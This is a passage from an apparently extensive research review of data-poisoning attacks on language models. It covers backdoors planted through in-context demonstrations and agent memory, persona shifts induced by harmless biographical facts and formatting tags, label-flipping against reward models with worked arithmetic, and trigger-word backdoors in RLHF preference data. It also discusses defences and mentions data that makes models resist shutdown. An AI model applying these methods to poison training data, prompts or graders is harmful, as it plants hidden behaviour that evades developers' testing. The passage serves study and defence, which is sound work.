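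The vehicle tests used twelve demonstrations, six of them poisoned. A small laboratory vehicle failed in 90% to 100% of trials when the trigger object was in view and in 20% to 25% when it was not. A prototype of a commercial self-driving vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten trials with the object present and in none without it. Five professional programmers reviewed 20 of the generated image programs and flagged none as suspicious. When they could also read the hidden function, they flagged 65%.

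The robots' behavior clearly changed, but the harmful part was in code the attacker had written. GPT-3.5 had only learned to add a function call when a certain word appeared. This may also explain why the same model resisted ICLAttack on film reviews. Labeling a glowing review negative contradicts the review's text, while adding a function with a harmless name doesn't contradict anything in the prompt.

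*MemoryGraft* (2025) offers better evidence that examples can change an agent's standards of conduct. Some agents store records of tasks they completed successfully and retrieve similar ones as examples for later work. The paper's attack uses ordinary documentation to plant false records of success in this memory. The agent then copied their unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, reusing stale results and running risky automation. A small number of poisoned records made up a large fraction of those retrieved for relevant tasks, so the poisoning rate was much higher in the prompt than in the memory. The attacker needs less access than ICLAttack assumes, because the agent adds the poisoned records to its own prompts.

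None of these studies poisoned the examples in the prompt of a grader, such as the story grader with its five worked examples. *BadJudge* (2025) planted a backdoor in a model that judges other models' answers, but did so by fine-tuning it. No study has tested whether one or two poisoned demonstrations could change a grader's standards.

### Adding trusted demonstrations

The defence usually proposed is to add clean demonstrations from a trusted source. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests this against backdoors planted in Llama-2-7B through training. On film reviews, five clean examples per label cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 99% to 17%, but that of a trigger sentence only from 99% to 60%. Adding an explanation to each example lowered the rates to 10% and 53%.

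The defence has worked less well against poison in the prompt itself. When Zhao and colleagues tried it against ICLAttack, the attack's average success rate fell from 94.3% to 83.7%. The rate fell from 85% to 53% on the largest of the five models but barely changed on the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues found that adding up to eight clean examples reduced the success rate of the attack on robot programs from 95.2% to 80.6%.

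Ren and colleagues got better results by choosing the clean examples carefully. In their formula, a clean example helps only if the task rule predicts its label better than the attack rule does. An example that paired the trigger with a different label would help most, but the defender does not know the trigger. Their defense, ICLShield, therefore picks half of its examples for their similarity to the demonstrations already in the prompt, and half because the model labels them correctly with high confidence.

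This defence cut the attack's success rate on film reviews from 93.3% to 33.1% for Llama-2-7B, from 47.6% to 17.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 7.2% to 3.9% for GPT-4o. In a test on one small model, adding more than six examples brought little further benefit. However, the defence lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 5.5 to 17 percentage points when four older models sorted news by topic. On OPT-66B, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 88% to 69%.

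A developer who has six trusted examples could use only those and discard the suspect ones. Adding trusted examples to a poisoned prompt makes more sense when someone else supplies the rest of the prompt. But an attacker with the access that ICLAttack assumes could remove the trusted examples or outnumber them with poisoned ones.

Clean examples can make a backdoor harder to find. When *BadJudge* tested them on a grader with a backdoor from fine-tuning, the grader's accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose from 53.8% to 85.0%, while the attack's success rate only fell from 95.0% to 93.8%. A developer who tested the grader on ordinary comparisons would have seen a large improvement while the backdoor still worked almost as well as before.

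## Harmless facts in a prompt that change a model's persona

A prompt can change how a language model answers questions about power or gender even when every example in it is true, harmless and about something else. This is a case of weird generalisation, in which a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled prompts with short biographical answers about Adolf Hitler (*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). Each example paired a question with a first-person answer, such as a question about birthplace with the answer Austria, near the German border. No single answer identified Hitler, and none was about ethics or politics.

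### What the facts did

In each fresh conversation, the researchers put a chosen number of facts in the prompt and then asked one of ten questions. Five questions were about identity, such as the model's name and year of birth. The other five asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought of women and men, what it would wish for, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and what philosophical thoughts it had. They asked each question 20 times for every number of facts, which gave 100 identity answers and 100 other answers. GPT-4o-mini checked whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the others for alignment from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

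Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time with about six facts in the prompt and almost always with 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 to 53, and was 20 to 30 with 32 facts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the identity in up to about 90% of answers, but its alignment score fell only to 70 to 80. Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the four. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these thresholds may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

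The five original questions made the effect look larger. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell from about 91 to 74. Many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society, leave little room for a persona to affect the answer, whereas the original five are mostly about opinions and wishes.

The fall in alignment depends on whose biography is in the prompt. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, ran a similar test with 44 characters on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. With the most facts in the prompt, the model took on harmful characters in 93% of answers about its identity, and its alignment score fell from 100 to 11. It took on benign characters such as Marie Curie in 97% of these answers, but its score stayed around 90. The facts in this test could include the character's name, so the identity was less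 hidden than in the Hitler experiment.

The number of facts needed also depends on how well known the person is. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, five of them generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, the model adopted the persona in 0.3% of answers with four facts, 10% with six, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. But the rate reached 80% to 100% for more famous figures and stayed at zero for obscure ones. The six-fact threshold therefore applies to one extremely famous person, and an attacker who wanted a less familiar character might not succeed with any number of facts.

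### Role-play or changed values

A reader who tried to replicate the Hitler experiment found that Llama's answers often mentioned the pattern. One answer, to a prompt with 15 facts, described them as an attempt to piece together someone's profile and did not take on the persona. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas induced through a prompt are "largely role-play".

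Sturgeon and colleagues found evidence for this in the model's internal activations. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. They then used it on claims that the historical figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. Biographical facts in the prompt changed Llama's output but had little effect on how it represented those claims internally.

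The probe measured beliefs about facts, though, and a model can play a tyrant without any false beliefs. It may matter little to someone who relies on the answers whether anything deeper has changed. If a grader or an agent acts in character, its grades and actions have the same consequences either way.

### Why one more fact can matter so much

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that explains the sudden change. They treat the model as choosing between two characters, its ordinary one and the persona, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how the odds change as examples accumulate:

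log-odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples that fit the persona. The prior, b, is the log-odds with no examples, and it is well below zero for a persona that the model rarely adopts. The weight of the evidence is γ. The discount, α, is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues included the discount because earlier studies had found that evidence in a prompt grows more slowly than the number of examples.

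The probability of the persona is σ(log-odds), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula for preferences. As the log-odds rise steadily, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The table uses b = −7.84, γ = 3.2 and α = 0.5, values chosen here so that the curve crosses one half at six facts.

| Facts in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of the persona | Added by the last fact |
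|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 1% | 1 point |
| 3 | −2.3 | 9% | 6 points |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50% | 16 points |
| 7 | 0.6 | 65% | 15 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% | 5 points |
| 15 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.5 points |

The first fact adds 3.2 to the persona's log-odds but raises its probability by only one point, because the persona starts out so improbable that even strong evidence leaves it unlikely. The sixth fact adds only 0.7 but raises the probability by 16 points, because near a probability of one half, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about a quarter of that amount. By the fifteenth fact the persona is almost certain, so more evidence barely changes the probability. An attacker who controls one example would therefore have little effect on most prompts but a large effect on one already near the threshold.

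Setting the log-odds to zero gives the threshold, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which is very sensitive to the prior. In the worked example, halving b to −3.92 cuts the threshold from six facts to one and a half. If a system prompt already pushed the model towards a character, one or two facts might complete the change, although none of these experiments tested that combination.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by giving Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched one of five personas, such as psychopathy or moral nihilism. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98 on held-out data. But the held-out data came from the same personas at different strengths of activation steering, a method that pushes a model towards a trait by changing its internal activations. The test therefore doesn't show that the formula can predict the threshold for a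 new persona in advance. The examples also displayed the trait openly, unlike a harmless fact such as someone's birthplace.

Berczi and colleagues report that the formula also fits their curve for Llama. It fits the GPT-4.1 curve less naturally, because the formula always approaches 100% as examples accumulate, whereas GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90%.

### When the attacker controls only part of the prompt

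In the main Hitler experiment, every example in the prompt supported the persona. If an attacker slipped two facts into a set of ten demonstrations, the other eight would still show an ordinary assistant. In Bigelow and colleagues' derivation, such examples are evidence against the persona, and Berczi and colleagues found that ordinary assistant answers slowed the change in persona. Two facts among ten demonstrations would probably have no visible effect.

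Tags can remove that protection. In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put formatting tags around only the Hitler facts. When the final question had the same tags, Llama answered as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to its normal behavior. Moving the tags to the ordinary answers reversed the result, so the tags caused the difference, not the content of the questions.

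The model seems to have given most weight to examples in the same format as the question, since the two halves would have roughly cancelled out if it had counted all the examples equally. Like the trigger sentences in film reviews, the tags create a backdoor, but this one changes how the model answers unrelated questions as well as the label it picks. Honest examples may therefore offer little protection if they are in a different format from the poison. However, half of this prompt was poisoned, and the result does not show how few tagged facts would be enough.

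One fact was enough for a large effect with the Terminator, who is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and a protector in the second, set in 1995. When the prompt contained a single fact about the character and gave the year as 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time, rising to between 70% and 79% with more facts. When the year was given as 1995, the rate was 2% to 8%. The year was itself a strong clue, so the effect was not due to the single fact alone. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 facts, although it had adopted the Hitler persona more easily than GPT-4.1. The prior in the formula thus seems to be specific to each combination of model and persona, and a model that resists one character may adopt another after very few facts.

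### Fine-tuning on the same kind of facts

The prompt experiments adapted earlier work on training. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography without uniquely identifying him. The model adopted his persona and gave misaligned answers on a wide range of subjects. In a second version, the researchers gave the facts a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved answers. The model then behaved like Hitler only when a question used that format. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough to produce this behavior. If each fact appeared once, the full set held about 3,000 examples.

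Fine-tuning also changed the model's answers with examples that had almost no effect in a prompt. After training on 208 examples of bird names used in the nineteenth century but not today, GPT-4.1 often answered as if it were living then, and said there were 38 American states. Training it to use old German names for cities now in Poland or Czechia, or to name only Israeli dishes, also changed its answers on unrelated subjects. Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 examples from each of these three datasets in a prompt and saw essentially no change.

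They suggest that a prompt can only call up a coherent character that appeared often in the model's original training data. That would explain why facts about Hitler in a prompt change the persona and a list of dishes does not, but it does not explain why fine-tuning on the same list succeeds. An argument by Betley and colleagues about the bird data may explain part of this difference. A model can fit that data equally well by behaving as if it is the nineteenth century all the time or only when asked about birds. They propose that fine-tuning favours the broad rule because the original training data contains many nineteenth-century speakers and none who sound old-fashioned only about birds. In a prompt, the narrow rule may be easier to follow because the model can continue a visible list. Nobody has tested this explanation for the difference between prompting and fine-tuning.

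Betley and colleagues did not test their datasets in a realistic attack or against any defence. OpenAI had also switched off its usual moderation checks for their research account, though the researchers believe some of their datasets would have passed.

### Contrary examples as a remedy

If facts about a persona raise the log-odds that a model adopts that persona, ordinary assistant answers should lower them. Berczi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filling the prompt with answers that contradicted the persona, such as a reply that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. After two passes through the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler in 71% of answers, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it did so in 99% of answers, and the examples recovered only 14%.

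In the models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight contrary examples made the Hitler identity more common. The researchers think the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it.

Whether the remedy worked depended even more on format when a tag triggered the persona. Contrary examples with the tag cut the identity rate from 60% to zero, while those without it raised the rate to 72%. A defender who doesn't know the tag could therefore add dozens of good examples and make the backdoor slightly stronger.

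Training can protect a model against persona facts in a prompt more reliably. Gautam and colleagues trained their Gemma model to give the same answer with such facts in the prompt as it gave without them. After training on 200 pairs based on Hitler, the model took on none of the 44 characters. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. But the model also stopped adopting harmless characters, which some users may want it to do.

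### Why checking examples one at a time fails

A reviewer who checks each Hitler fact separately will find nothing false or offensive, because only the combination identifies Hitler. If each fact is true of one person in ten and the facts are independent, any one of them describes hundreds of millions of people, but six together describe one person in a million. A reviewer would have to read the facts together and ask whose life they describe.

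In a set meant for an ordinary assistant, any claim to a birthplace is an easier clue, because an AI should not claim to have one. This clue would not help with examples for a fictional character or a companion app, where a life story is expected.

Even someone who reads the whole set may not foresee its effect when the connection between the examples and the behaviour is less obvious. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build thousands of fine-tuning sets, each with about 150 examples. Many looked like normal training data but caused an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read some of the sets and picked from a list of eight the behaviour that each would cause. They chose a behaviour that the set did cause in 63% of trials. Guessing would have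 given 50%, because most sets caused several of the listed behaviours. GPT-5.6, a frontier model, scored 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the sets caused.

These sets are a harder test than most reviewers would face, because the search controlled every example and favoured sets whose effects were hard to predict. The effects were also often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

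Removing examples one at a time and retesting the model would not reliably find the poison either. In the worked example, a prompt with 15 persona facts produces the persona 99% of the time, and deleting any one fact lowers that only to 98%. Each fact would look harmless in the test, although together they cause nearly all of the change.

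## Flipped preference labels and the learned reward

A little arithmetic shows how far one flipped label can move a reward model in the simplest case. Suppose people compare two styles of answer, a frank one (A) and a flattering one (B), and prefer A in nine comparisons out of ten. The reward model has only one number to learn, the gap between the reward for A and the reward for B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap is the one that gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, as in the data. This means that σ(gap) is 0.9, so that

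gap = ln(wins for A ÷ wins for B) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

### Ten pairs and a thousand pairs

If an attacker flips one of the labels for A, the count becomes eight to two and the gap falls to ln 4, or 1.39. How much this changes the language model depends on the next stage of RLHF. In theory, if the model starts out equally likely to use either style, full training brings the odds of A over B to e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1.

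| Labels flipped | Wins for A and B | Reward gap | Odds of A over B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 1 | 8 and 2 | 1.39 | 1 million to 1 |
| 2 | 7 and 3 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 4 and 6 | −0.41 | 1 to 58 |

The first flip shrinks the gap more than any later one, yet the model would still use the frank style almost every time. It would flatter in less than 2% of answers after three flips and in more than 98% after five. Real training stops long before the odds reach a billion to one, so the switch would be less abrupt. Still, an attacker gains little from the first few flips when honest annotators mostly agree, but may need only one or two flips when they are almost evenly split.

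If the same people make 1,000 comparisons and prefer A in 900 of them, the gap is again 2.20, but one flip moves it by only about 0.01. The attacker needs 400 flips instead of four to bring it to zero. That is 40% of the labels in both cases, so the number of flips needed grows in proportion to the number of honest comparisons of the same kind.

When the labels are unanimous, such as ten wins for A and none for B, no finite reward gap fits best, and training widens the gap until a penalty on large weights or the end of training stops it. Flipping one of those ten labels brings the best-fitting gap down to 2.20.

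### Two pairs that decide a feature

A large set gives this protection only if many of its pairs bear on the same question. Imagine 1,000 pairs whose responses differ in length, tone and accuracy. Only two pairs include a response that reveals a private person's home address, and both times the annotator preferred the response that kept the address private. If the reward is a weighted sum of features like these, a pair has no direct effect on the weight of a feature that is the same in both responses. The other 998 pairs therefore have almost no effect on the weight for revealing an address.

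Suppose the responses in those two pairs are otherwise equally good, and training adds a mild penalty of 0.05 times the square of the weight. The best-fitting weight is then about −2.13, so revealing an address lowers an answer's reward by roughly as much as flattery did in the first example. If the attacker flips one of the two labels, the labels cancel and the weight is zero. If the attacker flips both, the weight becomes +2.13 and the reward model gives the higher reward to the answer that reveals the address. Flipping both changes 0.2% of the labels, and accuracy on an ordinary test set would hardly move, because few test pairs would involve addresses either.

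The number of pairs whose responses differ on a feature matters more than the total size of the set. Another 10,000 pairs about tone would not help, but with ten more honestly labeled pairs about addresses, cancelling the weight would take six flips instead of one.

A reward model built from a language model does not separate its features so cleanly. It may treat addresses much like phone numbers or medical records, and correctly labeled pairs about those other kinds of data would then counteract the two flipped labels. The same connection could also spread a successful attack from addresses to phone numbers.

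### Promoting or demoting one response

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, measured how few flipped labels are needed to change the score of one chosen response. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels but cannot edit responses or add pairs. The attacker could be a hired annotator, or someone who bribes annotators or runs malware on their devices. In a promotion attack, the attacker wants the reward model to score the target response above as many others as possible, and the success rate is the share of other responses that the target outranks. A demotion attack has the opposite aim. The researchers made the task hard by promoting the response that an honestly trained model scored lowest and demoting the one that it scored highest.

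They compared two ways of choosing which labels to flip. The gradient-based method estimates how the trained rewards would respond to a small change in each label, then flips the labels with the largest estimated benefit. The distance-based method looks for pairs in which a response similar to the target lost, and flips those. (For demotion, it looks for pairs in which a similar response won.)

The tests covered safety comparisons for a language model, simulated robot movements, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. The table gives promotion results for the better method in each case.

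| Reward model | Labels flipped | Approximate number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 90 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 1% | 45 | 60–70% |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 5% | 225 | 100% |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | 10% | 450 | 100% |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 10% | 125 | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker2D, two other simulated robots | 10% | 125 | just over 50% |

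In the Atari games, the best attack succeeded nearly 50% of the time with 5% of labels flipped. Demotion was sometimes much easier than promotion. For Hopper, demotion succeeded almost every time with 1% of labels flipped, or about 12 pairs.

The 0.3% result on the safety data comes from a single run and depends on how that dataset was built. Wu and colleagues explain that it contains a limited range of prompts and responses, so many of the responses are identical or nearly identical. An attacker can therefore find many pairs with responses very similar to the target and flip their labels. This fits the coverage argument, since 90 flips aimed at one kind of response can outweigh 30,000 pairs that are mostly about something else. However, the reward model only learned to overrate one response, not to prefer harmful responses in general.

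The attack also affected a language model trained on the poisoned rewards. For a randomly chosen target response, which the model would otherwise have given less than 1% of the time, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. The lowest rate tested was 1%, while 0.3% was enough to corrupt the reward model, so the experiment does not show whether 90 flips would also have changed the language model.

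Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones. The gradient-based method was best on the simulated robots, but at budgets of 1% to 5% the distance-based method was about as good. The two performed similarly in the Atari games. On Amazon reviews, the distance-based method was clearly better against the neural network and slightly worse against the linear model. It was also the only practical method for LLaMA-7B, because the gradient calculations grow too large. The distance-based method's success is bad news for defenders, because a dishonest annotator with no access to the model could follow the same rule by eye, marking down answers that would otherwise beat the favoured kind. In the robot and Atari tests, the attacks also weakened only gradually as the attacker knew less of the dataset.

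On Amazon reviews, attacking the neural network took half as many flips to reach full success as attacking the linear model, although the two were almost equally accurate on clean test data (92.3% and 91.5%). This may be because the network was flexible enough to fit every label, including false ones. It fitted its clean training labels perfectly, while the linear model fitted 92.3% of them.

In all the settings, the attacks reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Wu and colleagues tested three standard defences: removing statistical outliers, removing the pairs that the model fitted worst, and ALIBI, a method that randomises labels to limit the effect of any one label. None made much difference on the safety data. On Amazon reviews with 10% of labels flipped, ALIBI lowered the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and of demotion to about 40%. Removing badly fitted pairs may fail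 because an attacker who flips most of the labels on one subject makes the remaining honest labels look like the errors. A more recent paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), changes the training method so that it tolerates a limited number of flips.

An attacker could plausibly control enough labels for the attack to work. Only 70 annotators produced the collection of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that the safety dataset comes from, so four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, giving each a small share of the work, and taking a majority vote on every pair.

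### Why some flips do more than others

Theorists have since studied the smallest number of flips that can produce a given result. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a correct label and a flipped one pull the score gap in opposite directions, with strengths that add up to 1 because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for every z. Each flip therefore changes the total pull by exactly 1, whatever the current scores.

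*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the corresponding result for log-linear DPO. In a log-linear model, the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping a label therefore shifts the training gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, regardless of the model's current weights, so an attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training starts. To install a target policy (a chosen pattern of behaviour), the attacker needs a set of flips whose combined shift cancels the clean-data gradient that would otherwise move the model away from that target.

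Flipping a label changes the fitted weight more when the two responses differ more in the feature. Suppose that politeness is the only feature, and that the responses differ by one point of politeness in some pairs and by four points in others. Flipping one label on a four-point pair has the same effect on the fitted weight as flipping four labels on one-point pairs. The single flip may be easier to notice, though, because a reviewer is more likely to question a label that marks a very rude answer as better than a very polite one.

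Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, generalise this substitution to many features. When a reward model has n fixed features and trains only the weights on them, the labels affect the result only through n totals, one for each feature. Each total is the sum, over all pairs, of the label times the pair's difference on that feature. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of labels give the same totals and therefore exactly the same reward model. An attacker can start from any existing attack and search for the set of labels that gives the same totals with the fewest flips. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

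The search reduces the number of flipped labels most when the data are redundant, meaning that pairs far outnumber features. In simulations, reductions appeared once there were about five pairs per feature. Kusaka and colleagues took an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer, and looked for versions that flip fewer labels on three preference datasets. They used DPO to train three models whose final layers have between 3,072 and 5,120 features.

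| Dataset | Pairs | Reduction in the number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20% to 30% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8% to 13% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | none |

The reductions are modest. On HH-RLHF, even the version of the attack that used the fewest flips needed about 5,600. It also had a weaker effect on all three models, making the smallest model's answers 27% longer instead of 55%, so part of the reduction in flips may come from the attack's weaker effect. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attacks that used fewer flips were about as strong overall as the original.

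The third dataset has fewer training pairs than the models have features, so it has no redundancy for an attacker to exploit. The same would be true of most small sets. With 15 or even 1,000 pairs, an attacker could not use redundancy to reduce the number of flips needed on a reward model with thousands of features. But such a set is also likely to have very few pairs on any one feature, so the attacker may not need many flips anyway. A method such as PReF, which fits only a few weights for each user from 15 comparisons, could be vulnerable both because it has redundancy to exploit and because it has so few comparisons to flip.

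Kusaka and colleagues also prove that a richer set of features never reduces the number of flips the attack needs, as long as the features stay fixed and can express everything the smaller set could. Larger reward models are not necessarily safer, though. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with Amazon reviews, the attacker needed fewer flips against the more flexible model. The two results are compatible because the theorem covers attacks that must reproduce one exact reward function, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker only needed the target to outrank other responses.

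### When no set of flips is enough

The same arithmetic limits what an attacker can do. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so the vectors for two responses can differ by at most 2, and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If the clean data's gradient at the target has size G, an exact attack needs at least G/(2β) flips. That gradient is a sum over the clean pairs, so adding honest pairs that disagree with the target raises this minimum, but repeating pairs on unrelated subjects does not.

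A tighter limit takes account of direction. Flips reinforce each other when they concern the same quality, and largely go to waste when they concern different ones. If every shift has length 1, the combined shift from K flips can be no longer than

√(K + μK(K − 1))

where μ is the greatest similarity between the directions of any two shifts, from 0 for directions at right angles to 1 for identical ones. Ten flips can therefore move the gradient by at most 3.2 if μ is 0 and by 10 if μ is 1. If the clean data pull away from the target harder than that, no attacker with ten flips can reach it, however cleverly they choose.

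Real data can fall almost anywhere in this range. Yang and colleagues drew two samples of 401 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In a random sample, μ was 0.81, so ten flips of length 1 could produce a shift of up to 9.1. In a sample selected for diversity, μ was 0.26, which lowers the limit to 5.8. Because μ depends on the two most similar pairs in the set, a single near-duplicate can make the guarantee almost useless even if all the other pairs are different. Yang and colleagues give a second condition, based on the matrix of all the shifts, that is less sensitive to a single near-duplicate.

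A developer would have trouble using either condition as a safety certificate. Each covers one target policy at a time, and failing it does not prove that an attack exists. The calculation also requires the clean labels, which nobody has if untrusted annotators produced the original labels.

To test their methods for choosing flips, Yang and colleagues selected seven labels at random from 50 pairs, calculated the policy that flipping them would produce, and made it the target. Two search methods then found exactly those seven labels. The faster one, which repeatedly picks the flip that best matches the remaining distance to the target, took about a seventh of a millisecond. In their other runs, retraining on the flipped labels produced a policy about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. The seven-label test shows that the search can work, but the target was chosen to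 be reachable, and the attacker flipped 14% of the labels. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, and an arbitrary target may be impossible to reach.

### Writing new pairs instead of flipping labels

Flipping a label shifts the vote more than adding a pair does, because a flip removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. In the first example, cancelling a lead of nine to one takes four flips or eight new pairs. But an attacker who writes new pairs can make the responses differ as much as possible on the feature that matters, and can also hide a trigger in them.

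Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, work out how many new pairs it takes to make a model adopt a target policy. Their attacker knows everything about the training process and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. When there are no clean data, the answers are simple:

pairs for RLHF ≤ λ × (length of the target's reward weights)² / 0.278, rounded up

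pairs for DPO ≈ λ × (distance from the starting model to the target)² / 0.278

Here λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights or, for DPO, on moving the weights away from those of the starting model. The attacker's pairs can all be copies of one another. The DPO formula ignores a small allowance for landing near the target instead of exactly on it. In the home address example, λ was 0.1 and the weight was 2.13, so the RLHF formula gives 1.6, which rounds up to two pairs. A weak penalty therefore lets a couple of examples set a standard when nothing else in the data contradicts them.

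With n clean pairs already in the dataset, the number of poisoned pairs that would certainly be enough for RLHF grows in proportion to n. For reward weights of length 1 and 1,000 clean pairs, the bound is about 7,200. This bound rests on the pessimistic assumption that every clean pair opposes the target as strongly as possible, so the number actually needed could be far smaller. If only two clean pairs bear on the feature that the attacker cares about, for example, a few poisoned ones could outweigh them. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset, but the theorem shows only that such a number is sufficient.

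Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists poisoning better than RLHF does when the target is far from the starting model. Their lower bound for DPO grows with the square of that distance, so a drastic change of behaviour takes many more poisoned pairs than a slight one. However, the bound subtracts the number of clean pairs, so with a large clean dataset it falls below zero and provides no guarantee. It also depends on a penalty for moving the weights, which the original DPO objective does not include, and it disappears when that penalty, λ, is zero. The comparison is therefore most relevant to small sets and to developers who deliberately hold the model close to its starting point.

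### From linear models to language models

These theorems all apply to models with fixed features, but training a language model usually changes its features as well as the weights on them. A reward model comes closest to the theory when developers freeze the underlying language model and train only a final linear layer. The n totals then determine the learned reward. However, an attacker must still flip whole labels, while Kusaka and colleagues' proofs allow fractions of a flip.

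When the whole network is trained, part of the theory still holds. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but this amount now depends on the current weights and changes throughout training. If the flips cancel the clean data's gradient at the target, the target becomes a point where training could stop. A neural network can have many such points, so training might settle at a different one. RLHF adds more uncertainty because reinforcement learning has to turn the distorted reward into behaviour.

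For networks with changeable features, Kusaka and colleagues can analyse only a worst case, in which the features happen to adapt in the attacker's favour and the labels have to match a single total instead of thousands. The attack would then need very few flipped labels, but they consider this case too pessimistic to describe real training. When they trained entire language models, the attack still needed up to 30% fewer flipped labels, so the redundancy does seem to carry over. But developers cannot use these results or the other theorems to calculate how many flipped labels a particular language model will withstand.

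## Trigger phrases hidden in preference data

An annotator who hides a secret word in a few hundred preference pairs can make a reward model favour harmful answers whenever the word appears, while it scores everything else normally. Ordinary tests are therefore less likely to expose this attack than flipped labels without a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave the first full demonstration in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They needed about 210 poisoned pairs out of 42,500 to corrupt the reward model, and about ten times as many to make a language model trained on its scores respond to the word.

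### From the annotator to the reward model

The attacker in this study is one of the annotators who write requests and pick the better of two responses. The attacker writes harmful requests, adds the secret word and marks the more harmful response as better. If the attack works, the finished model refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word. The poisoned requests don't stand out by their subject, because honest annotators also write harmful requests to teach the model to refuse them.

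Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker by adding the word to some conversations in Anthropic's public harmlessness dataset and swapping their labels. They then trained reward models built from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. The table shows how often each reward model scored the safer of two responses higher.

| Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | 7B, word absent | 7B, word present | 13B, word present |
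|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| about 210 | 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| about 1,300 | 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| about 2,100 | 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| about 4,250 | 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A model that reversed every judgment when the word appeared would still score about 27%, because the unpoisoned 7B model disagrees with the human labels in about that share of cases. By that measure, 210 pairs took the 7B model two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal, and 2,100 pairs took it nearly all the way.

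Without the trigger word, the 7B model's accuracy did not fall at any poisoning rate, and the 13B model's fell by at most 1.6 percentage points, so a standard test would have shown little sign of the attack. The attack also worked with six other triggers. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, instead of random ones, made little difference overall.

### From the reward model to the language model

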